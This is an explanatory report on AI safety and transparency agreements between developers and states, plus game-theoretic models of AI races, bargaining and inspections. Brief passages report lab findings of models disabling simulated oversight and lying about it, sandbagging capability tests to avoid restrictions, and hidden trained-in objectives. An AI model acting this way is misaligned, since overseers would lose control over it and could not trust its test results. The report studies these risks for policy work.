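# Transparency and safety agreements between AI developers and states as a safeguard against worst-case outcomes

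## What are these agreements, and what are they meant to prevent?

Transparency and safety agreements are promises, laws and international declarations in which AI companies, and states with a stake in the most capable AI systems, commit to disclose what those systems can do and to hold back where the danger is too great. Several date from the last months of 2026. On 29 September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 9 November, President Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. By early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others had accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles, as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

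Such agreements also cover everyday harms, but this report focuses on worst-case outcomes, meaning disasters on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control, mass death, lasting tyranny or vast suffering.

### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise to a government that carries no penalty of its own. In the White House Accord, for example, the signatories agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to oversee the monitoring, bring in an outside assessor and have a committee of the board receive the findings, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. A transparency obligation is a legal duty to disclose information to the public or to an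 authority. For example, a statute might require a developer to publish its safety plan before it releases a model.

That plan is usually a safety framework, a document in which a developer ties named levels of dangerous capability, called capability thresholds, to the safeguards it will apply. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model that reaches it gets extra safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

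An incident report is a notice that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm, sent to an authority or to another state. A developer would file one if an AI agent under test broke into an outside company's computers.

Verification means that someone other than the party that made a promise checks whether it is kept. An outside assessor does this under the White House Accord, and a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute can also do it. The value of the check depends on who does it and how. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or require a single testing method.

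### Who owes what to whom

A developer that publishes a safety framework makes its promise to the public, and no one in particular can demand that it keep that promise. The Dumfries House Principles are close to this type because a nonprofit, the Ditchley Foundation, drafted them. A promise to a government has a specific recipient, which has powers of its own even if the text contains no sanction. Legislators can also turn the promise into a legal duty later, a possibility that the White House Accord mentions.

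Developers can also make promises to one another, but competition law is an obstacle. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants companies to slow development together and has noted that the US government would have to issue a narrow waiver. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The White House Accord provides for regular meetings between the companies on safety standards. The Center for AI Safety thinks this could be the accord's most important provision if it works as the waiver Amodei sought.

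The remaining type is agreements between states. One document may combine several types. The Paris Call, for example, was signed by six states and ten companies, but not by the United States, China, Google or Meta, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The governments that signed promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, while the developers took on duties about their own models.

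The other way to sort agreements is by what they demand, from the least intrusive demand to the most:

- disclose: tell the public or an authority what a model can do and what its known risks are;
- allow testing: let qualified outsiders examine it;
- report incidents: give notice when something goes wrong, or nearly does;
- apply safeguards: filter dangerous answers, vet users, limit what a system may touch;
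- stop: halt the training, release or use of a model.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes commitments in the Paris Call in nearly all of these categories. However, the developers agreed only to have mechanisms for interrupting their systems, which does not oblige them to use those mechanisms. Stanciuc reports that the signatories set no shared risk limits, so each must judge for itself when to interrupt a system. The French presidency's communiqué includes no timetable or system of sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

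The milder demands support the stricter ones. Many safety frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which a developer applies a given safeguard if a test shows a given capability. Outsiders who cannot see the test result cannot tell whether the condition has been met. Developers also know much that others do not, including what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development, and how the model did on internal tests. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since disclosure can reveal trade secrets or weaken security, but it still leaves governments deciding with less information than the companies they are dealing with.

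### The worst-case outcomes and the routes to them

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* names mass loss of life and permanent loss of human control as worst outcomes. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* lists extinction, the disempowerment of humanity, vast numbers of deaths and a dystopian world. It is useful to distinguish five outcomes, because secrecy and haste lead to them in different ways.

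Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the severe cases: the system has abilities that could undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. In laboratory tests, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time could not cause a real loss of control, partly because they failed at long tasks, but that the length of the tasks they could manage was increasing rapidly. Leading companies use systems internally that are more capable than any they sell, so secrecy may keep outsiders from seeing the first warning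 signs. Companies also have a reason to hurry, because one that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. The same pressure affects how much access a company gives a system before anyone has checked it properly.

People could use AI models to help them kill on a large scale, most often discussed in the case of biological weapons. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. It is less clear how much models help in practice. One recent trial found that models without safeguards gave substantial help, compared with the internet alone, on harmless tasks that stand in for acquiring a weapon. Earlier trials, which had small samples and used weaker models,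 found little or no effect. A developer in a hurry can release a model before such tests are finished, and if it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall them. Secrecy is harder to deal with, because officials need to know what a model can do with pathogens, but publishing the details could help an attacker. The signatories of the Paris Call therefore agreed to publish only the non-sensitive results of evaluations.

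The argument that AI could cause a war between great powers rests more on reasoning about rivalry than on tests of AI models. Governments increasingly treat AI as strategically important, and Bengio and colleagues note that a country may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow its own developers if it believes other countries are not doing the same. A state that cannot see how far its rival has got may assume the worst, race harder, or attack while it still can. If an AI agent accidentally broke into a foreign power grid, the intrusion might also look like a deliberate act of war, especially if the two governments did not talk to each other. Formal models of racing and conflict can be used to study whether more openness calms or inflames such a rivalry.

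Advanced AI might make tyranny much harder to end, because machines could replace the soldiers and officials dictators have always depended on, who could refuse orders. *Priority areas*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on reducing future suffering, lists malevolent people in power as a danger to humanity's long-term course. Secrecy would help such people. Some researchers fear that a small group inside a developer could tamper with training to plant hidden objectives in a model that millions use, giving the group covert influence over it. Experiments have shown that models can be trained to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established that the method would work in practice, and other researchers expect ordinary security measures to prevent it. Malevolent leaders would also benefit if an army or a police force adopted AI systems before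 legislatures had settled who may command them.

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering far greater than any that has existed so far. It differs from extinction because the victims would be alive. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) distinguishes incidental s-risks, which are side effects of otherwise desirable activities, agential s-risks, in which someone causes the suffering on purpose, and natural s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts several agential s-risks among the largest when size is weighted by probability. For example, in a conflict between powerful AI systems, one side could threaten atrocities to extract concessions and then carry out the threat. The Center therefore favours designing such systems to be more cooperative. An incidental s-risk might result from haste. If some future AI systems could suffer, an industry could copy them by the billion before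 anyone had investigated whether they could. These scenarios go far beyond present evidence. In *Avoiding the Worst*, Baumann concentrates on s-risks that he considers both realistic and avoidable.

What an agreement would have to cover differs from one outcome to the next:

| Outcome | What an agreement would have to reveal | What it would have to restrain |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Tests for deception, evasion of oversight and self-copying, including on models in internal use only | Access to critical systems; training or use beyond an agreed capability threshold |
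| Mass-casualty misuse | Weapons-related test results, in confidence; attempts at misuse | Release of dangerous weights; access for unvetted users |
| War between great powers | Enough about each side's progress and military uses to dispel false alarms; accidents that could pass for attacks | AI in nuclear command; AI-run attacks on a rival's infrastructure |
| Lasting tyranny | Who can instruct the most capable models; hidden objectives; use by police and armed forces | Command by one person or office without a check from outside |
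| S-risks | How systems behave in bargaining and under threat; any evidence that they can suffer | Systems built to make or carry out cruel threats; mass copying of systems that might suffer |

### What one agreement leaves uncovered

The agreements of 2026 mainly address the risks in the upper rows of the table. The monitoring in the White House Accord is aimed particularly at cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and at models that break into systems unintentionally. The evaluations under the Paris Call are to give special attention to malicious use and loss of control. A developer could honour all these commitments and still supply a safe, well-tested and obedient model to a government that used it to abolish elections. Success against loss of control may even make this easier, because a model that reliably follows orders is more useful to a would-be tyrant.

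An agreement can also fail to cover some of the relevant developers. If all frontier developers stopped training larger models, loss of control would presumably become less likely, but specialised biological design tools, many of them made by others, would remain available. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Some remedies also conflict with each other. Publishing a model's weights makes it harder for one company or state to monopolise the technology, but it also gives the model to anyone who wants to remove its safeguards.

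### Are these outcomes too speculative to govern by?

Many people doubt that these worst-case outcomes will happen. Some experts argue that AI systems will never acquire the abilities that loss of control requires, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. On biological weapons, sceptics point out that a novice with excellent instructions must still obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. President Trump, who published the White House Accord, has called claims about AI risk a "hoax". Sceptics also worry that rules written for imagined disasters may entrench measures that do not work, and may delay medical research or cyber defence that would have saved people.

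Bengio and colleagues accept much of this. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks ineffective or harmful policy, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. They also report that experts disagree about loss of control, with some considering human extinction plausible and others dismissing it. They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

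The usual reply to the sceptics is that some of these outcomes allow no second attempt, so a government that waits for proof may get it too late to use. By itself, this argument could justify almost any restriction, because one can always imagine a large enough catastrophe. It is more convincing when it also considers the burden of the measure. A duty to report incidents or publish test results takes staff time and makes developers give up some commercial secrecy, but a legislature can repeal it, and it produces the evidence that the sceptics say is missing. A halt to training is a much heavier burden and needs a correspondingly stronger case. The case is also stronger for misuse and loss of control, which have at least laboratory results behind them, than for war, tyranny and s-risks, where the arguments are mostly theoretical.

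Sceptics who trust monitoring have partly conceded the point, because someone has to do the monitoring and people outside the company have to be able to see the results. Those outsiders also cannot take a reassuring result at face value. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous capability when told in the prompt that a high score would lead to restrictions, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often. An agreement that relies on test results therefore needs a way to check the tests.

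## When does openness between rivals reduce danger, and when does it add to it?

An agreement that makes developers or states disclose what their AI systems can do also informs their rivals. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study what rivals do with such knowledge. Some of their models describe a race in which haste can cause an accident, and others describe bargaining that can end in war. In both kinds of model, openness can reduce or increase the danger, depending on what the rivals learn and how evenly matched they are.

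### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

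A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by an amount L. The leader picks a safety level s, and the laggard then has two options. If it stays behind, the leader's system works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e) × s to the laggard. If it wants to win, it must make up for the lead by cutting its own safety to just below s − L, and winning at that level is worth about s − L. Overtaking therefore pays only if

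s − L > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > L / e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level s to L / e, its lead divided by the enmity, or to 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which would be worth nearly 0.3 to it, against 0.25 for staying behind. At 0.4 both options are worth 0.2, so the laggard has no reason to overtake. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The laggard now gets nothing from the leader's success and would drop every precaution to prevent it, so the leader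 can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead.

### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that do not know even that. The second case is less odd than it sounds, because a laboratory may know its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

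| Enmity | Range of capabilities | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Teams that know nothing are the most careful. Each has an even chance of winning anyway, and cutting safety would put at risk a victory it might have had without the cut.

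A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and is careful if it is strong, because a strong team expects to win. A disaster is then likely only if both teams are weak, since otherwise a strong, careful team wins. When both capabilities are known, even a strong team takes risks if its rival is close behind. If capabilities vary widely, two teams are more likely to be close together than to both be weak, which is why openness is more dangerous than secrecy in the second and fourth rows.

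In the third row, by contrast, openness reduces danger. Enmity is moderate and capabilities vary little, so under secrecy many teams think they are weak and cut corners on safety. Under openness, a team that sees it is clearly behind can give up, because it still gets some benefit from the leader's success.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest sharing information in some situations and keeping it secret in others. They acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust and therefore to reach agreements, a drawback their model leaves out. They propose using shared technology, joint projects and common aims to reduce enmity, which lowers the risk whatever the teams know. Merging teams usually lowers the risk too.

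These results depend on several assumptions. The highest score always wins, however small the margin, so two close rivals each have a strong incentive to take fewer precautions than the other. Only the winner's precautions matter. Safety always slows development, and at a fixed rate. The teams choose once, cannot make agreements, and do not decide what to reveal. Researchers still commonly assume that safety slows development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, describes unsafe development as both faster and easier. The same paper warns that racing encourages secrecy, so what rivals know about each other is partly a result of the race, whereas Armstrong and colleagues treat it as given.

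### What changes when luck matters

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and a number called decisiveness sets how much a lead counts compared with luck. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 88% when it is 10, and almost always when it is 50. The earlier model corresponds to infinite decisiveness.

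Luck can reverse the earlier result even between bitter rivals. In one set of calculations with enmity at 0.9, openness was safer than secrecy when decisiveness was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a great deal and a state gains little by cutting safety. Close rivals that can see each other quickly become more careful in response, while under secrecy, states that believe they are weak keep taking risks for longer.

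Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps most early in the development of a technology, when nobody knows which approach will work, and that secrecy is safer in the final stages or in a well-established field. This advice is hard to apply to AI because nobody can measure decisiveness directly. The race may already be in its dangerous late phase if present methods lead straight to transformative systems, but it may still be early if another breakthrough is needed. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can make states take unnecessary risks.

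Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. They cite the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, as a case where openness made things worse. President Eisenhower had treated speed as a low priority for the American satellite programme until the launch showed him that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead.

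The missile case is weaker evidence than it first appears. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, and it built most of them after learning how few its rival had. Ignorance may explain why the race started, but not why the United States kept building.

A large gap between rivals does not always make a race safer either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a laggard waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that related work by Stafford and others found that a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. Showing a bitter rival how far behind it is may therefore not persuade it to give up.

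Real people may also respond to a race differently from the ideally rational players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but it built up a risk for the person who chose it, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. Attitudes to risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices, which were also influenced by what opponents did, participants' own early choices and fear of falling behind. A game between two individuals differs greatly from a contest between companies or states, but the result suggests that news of a rival's lead can change behaviour even when the dangers stay the same.

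### Why rational rivals fight

Rivals may also fight over who controls a technology, or over the power it brings. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that because war is costly, under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both sides prefer to fighting. Two things can stop rational states from reaching it. One is private information, where a party knows something about its own strength or intentions that its rival does not, and has a reason to misrepresent it. The other is a commitment problem, where a party would gain by breaking a promise later, so others do not believe the promise now.

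For example, suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. A's probability of winning is 0.6, but B believes it is only 0.3.

- A expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war, so it will not accept less than 50.
- B thinks that it would win with a probability of 0.7, so it expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 and will not accept less than 60.

Together they demand 110, but there is only 100 to divide, so no deal exists while B holds this belief. If B learns the truth, it expects only 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 from a war, and any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. The deal was impossible only because B overestimated its payoff from war by 30, which is more than the 20 that the two sides would save by avoiding war.

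A cannot solve the problem just by telling B how strong it is, because a weak A would say the same thing. If A's true chance were 0.3, it would settle for as little as 20, but a successful bluff would bring it at least 50. B therefore needs evidence that a weak A could not produce, such as a demonstration or an inspection.

Better information does not solve a commitment problem, and it may make one worse. Suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning a war is 0.3 today and will rise to 0.6 next year, when A finishes a new AI system. The disputed prize pays out over many years, and A can reopen any settlement. B expects 60 from a war today. If B waits, A will be strong enough to insist on at least 50, leaving B with at most 50. Nothing will hold A to a promise not to use its new strength, so B does better by attacking now. If A had kept its progress secret, B might have seen no reason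 to attack. For the same reason, announcing that an AI system will soon give one state a decisive advantage could be dangerous even if it is true.

Later writers have disputed parts of this account. Fearon also discussed prizes that the parties cannot divide, and Powell (2006) argued that these cases are really commitment problems. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly a matter of chance. On that view, more openness could make war less likely, but no one could use it to predict which crises will end peacefully.

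### Inspections that reveal too much

An inspection could give B the evidence it needs, but inspectors may also learn other things. This difficulty is central to the explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). In the paper's main model, one state might arm in secret, and the other monitors it under a deal. For the deal to work, monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that the first state is better off complying. It must also not reveal so many weaknesses that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

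Inspections thorough enough to deter cheating can also reveal enough to make an attack more likely to succeed. In a simplified example, a state would gain 30 from secret arming if it went unnoticed and lose 20 if inspectors discovered it. On average, the state gains nothing by cheating once the chance of discovery reaches 60%, since 0.4 × 30 = 0.6 × 20. If inspections with a 50% chance of discovering cheating would already reveal how to win a quick war, no level of inspection would be both effective and safe. If inspections became dangerous only at 80%, any level between 60% and 80% would work.

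Coe and Vaynman prove that, without this trade-off, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, by increasing monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Both would then save the costs of arming and conflict. Coe and Vaynman therefore think the fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare.

One of Coe and Vaynman's examples is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Its government believed the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries that the programmes had ended, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this contributed to the 2003 war. The case shows that refusing an inspection does not prove a state is breaking its promises.

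The trade-off is worse when the weapon is small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian products, and when the places that need inspecting contain other secrets. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons. AI is difficult to limit by these standards. A large data centre is easy to see, but the same chips can serve a commercial chatbot, a military system or a prohibited training run. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell these uses apart might also see a company's research or a government's secret work. Technical inspection methods could ease the trade-off if they revealed only whether a developer had complied.

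### Threats, s-risks and conditional disclosure

Future AI systems might bargain on behalf of states or companies, or for goals of their own. Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, applies the theory of conflict to this possibility. It covers failures of cooperation among actors whose AI is powerful enough to affect the long-term course of civilisation. Such failures include destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas, in which each party follows its own interest and all end up worse off. The agenda's central topics include credibility and peaceful ways of bargaining.

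The link to s-risks is threats to make others suffer, which put pressure on anyone who cares about the victims. A party that makes such a threat would usually rather win the concession than carry out the threat. But it may still do so if the target mistakes the threat for a bluff, or if both sides have committed to incompatible demands. AI systems that could copy minds or run large simulations might inflict such suffering on an enormous scale.

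The earlier example shows why greater destructive power does not remove this danger. If each side lost 1,000 in a war instead of 10, B's mistaken belief would no longer prevent a deal, because any division of the prize would be far better than war. However, A might irrevocably commit to fight unless it received 80, expecting B to give way. If B made the same commitment at the same time, the two demands would add up to 160, more than the whole prize, and both sides would have to fight. Bargaining would perhaps fail less often, but each failure would be much worse.

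This remains an argument about possible systems, with little direct evidence. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, cite one small experimental result from 2017. An AI agent that learned to negotiate by trial and error failed to reach agreement with humans more often than one that learned by imitating people. The experiment involved much simpler systems than those in the agenda, and it studied ordinary failed negotiations, not threats.

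DiGiovanni and Clifton's own contribution is a possible way around the problem of revealing too much. They illustrate the problem with two countries on the verge of war over some territory. The first does not know whether the second is strong or weak. Inspectors could find out, but they would also learn which of two places is the second country's weak point. The first country would launch a surprise attack if it knew the weak point, but would not risk guessing, because a wrong guess would hurt it more than a right one would help. The second country therefore refuses the inspection even if it is strong. If the first country thinks the second is unlikely enough to be strong, they fight a war that information about the second's strength could have prevented.

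In many simpler situations, a party that can prove facts about itself ends up revealing everything, because others take its silence as a bad sign. Here that pressure does not force disclosure, because even a strong country has a good reason to stay silent. A promise to disclose without conditions is not enough.

DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore let each party submit a commitment that depends on the commitments of the others. The second country could commit to opening its bases only if the first has bound itself to accept a fair settlement and not to attack. They prove that such commitments let the parties reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. This includes every outcome that meets this minimum and cannot be improved for one party without making another worse off. Parties that keep to the arrangement share their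 information with one another. If one of them deviates, the others withhold their information from it and punish it.

They also show how computer programs could make such commitments by examining and simulating one another. To prevent an endless series of simulations, each program cooperates unconditionally with some small probability. A deviating party can exploit this slightly, but lowering the probability reduces the possible gain.

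The theorem proves that good outcomes can be stable, but not that the parties will find them. There may be many such outcomes, and the parties may disagree about which is fair. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither present AI systems nor human institutions can make commitments as strong as the theorem assumes. A party would have to prove that the code it shared actually controlled its behaviour, and sharing the code might reveal the secrets it wanted to protect. They suggest placing copies of the AI systems in a secure environment where the copies could inspect each other and report only the agreed results. Developers would probably have to coordinate in advance so that their systems could understand one another's commitments.

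### Which information to share

**Relative capability** is the hardest case. Telling a rival the truth about one's strength can prevent a war that would start from a misjudgment of it. It can also make two close competitors cut back on safety, or give a declining state a reason to attack before it falls further behind. In the race models, openness about capability is safer when progress depends heavily on luck and, in some cases, when enmity is low. Secrecy is safer when the rivals are close and a small lead decides the outcome. A leader could also offer a laggard something in return for staying out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager study a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries, and they find that it can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer.

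The case for sharing safety methods is stronger. Suppose a new method halves the speed a team loses for each unit of safety. In the first race example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader could then choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. The benefit depends on the method not helping the laggard catch up. If sharing it also cut the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level would return to 0.4. A technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable, so developers would have to assess each method separately.

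The models are less informative about dangers that developers have found, because the models generally assume that everyone already knows the odds of disaster. Real developers may not know them. The *Triple Risk* paper cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence (AI with a broad, human-like range of abilities), and some of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states take more care when they expect a disaster to harm them more, and less care when they race against a rival that fears a disaster less. Convincing evidence of a danger could therefore make both sides more cautious, including the side that already knew about it. Details useful to an attacker would still have to stay confidential.

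Anyone can claim to have good intentions, so evidence that a party is keeping a promise is more useful than a statement of intent. Such evidence matters most if rivals would hold back as long as others did. Some supporters of racing instead treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does and news of a rival's restraint would change nothing. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this view overestimates the benefits of racing and overlooks how one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If they are right, reliable evidence of restraint could slow both sides down. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that such evidence should show compliance and as little else as possible.

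### Where the models do not fit AI developers

AI development has no agreed finish line. Companies release one model after another, and a company that is behind can still cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied a version of their model in which the loser's precautions also count, and found that the danger increased. Each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival, so it takes fewer of them. This version seems closer to real AI development than a race in which only the winner matters.

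Safety work also does not always slow developers down. Customers may refuse to buy a model that deletes their files or ignores instructions, which gives developers a commercial reason to fix at least some problems. This incentive is weaker for rare disasters that would mostly harm non-customers, and weaker still for models a company uses only internally.

Information is also much simpler in these models than in reality. Developers publish test scores when they release an AI system, so their competitors know roughly how capable it is. They know less about unreleased systems and how much progress each company expects. Companies choose when to reveal these things, and may exaggerate their progress to attract investors or play down a danger to avoid regulation. Emery-Xu and colleagues name voluntary disclosure and spying as subjects for later research, since the parties in their model do neither.

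Finally, the race models include no government above the competitors. They compare secrecy with full openness among rivals, but a developer could also tell a public authority about an unreleased model in confidence. The authority could then require safeguards without showing one company how far along another was. This would avoid much of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues identified, as long as the authority kept the information secret and had the power to act on it. Two rival states have no such authority above them, so they face the bargaining problems more directly than two companies in the same country.

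## What have AI developers promised governments?

A public authority can receive confidential information about a model only if the developer shares it. Since 2023, the largest developers have made governments a series of voluntary promises to test their models, report on them and, in extreme cases, not build a model whose dangers they cannot contain. The promises made before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, but some are formally still in force, and later ones repeat much of their content.

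### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). The original text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The table pairs each promise with evidence that could show a company had kept it.

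| Promise | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| 1. Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find their flaws ("red-teaming") | Test reports covering weapons, hacking, control of physical systems and self-copying |
| 2. Work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards | Membership of a forum for such warnings, and a record of warnings sent |
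| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Secure storage, a short list of people with access, a programme to detect insider threats |
| 4. Encourage outsiders to report flaws | A bounty scheme that covers AI systems |
| 5. Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | Working watermarks or records of origin, and a tool that reads them |
| 6. Publish each model's capabilities, limits and suitable uses | A report for every major release, including safety tests |
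| 7. Prioritise research on risks to society | Staff, money and published work on bias, privacy and child safety |
| 8. Develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate change | Research projects and training programmes |

Much of the right-hand column is inference, because the text seldom specifies what would count as proof. Wang and colleagues had the same problem when they scored the companies, and had to break the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording. The seventh promise, for example, became four questions about whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company could plausibly claim to do all four without changing anything.

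It is also hard to verify how well companies protect their model weights, which could give an attacker a dangerous model with no safeguards if stolen. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in public, and they promised to publish little beyond their safety reports, including their red-teaming procedures. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a company's silence whether its weights are well guarded.

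The red-teaming promise covered several routes to a worst-case outcome. Testers were to examine whether a model made biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to acquire, and whether it could copy itself. However, the promise applied only to major public releases, so a company could use a more capable model internally for months without having to red-team it.

### Which models the 2023 promises covered

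In July 2023, the model-specific promises applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead applied them to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model.

Suppose overall power could be measured on a single scale, with the best model on the market at 100 and a second company's best at 70. If the second company released a model at 95, the promises would not apply under the July wording, but they would under the September wording, because the model was more powerful than the company's own previous best. If the company then released a cheaper model at 90, even the September promises would not apply, although that model might help a weapon-maker just as much.

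Both versions define scope by how a model ranks against others, but the danger depends on what the model can do. As the industry advances, a model with the same dangerous ability can fall outside the scope just because better models exist. The September text was also looser because companies had to give the listed dangers significant attention only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". That is reasonable for a company like Adobe, which is unlikely to build a model that designs pathogens, but it leaves each company to decide what is relevant.

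The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Several US states have since passed laws on frontier models, but nobody has settled whether those laws meet that condition. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments survived the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI, but that nobody created a mechanism to monitor them. *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (People of Color in Tech, March 2025) reported that Anthropic had taken the commitments off its website. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that the company still intended to honour them.

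### The Hiroshima code

On 30 October 2023, the G7 group of wealthy democracies agreed on eleven guiding principles for advanced AI and a voluntary code of conduct for developers, the National Law Review reported. They called the effort the Hiroshima Process, after the city that hosted their summit that year. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is guidance, and developers make no commitment under it unless they endorse it.

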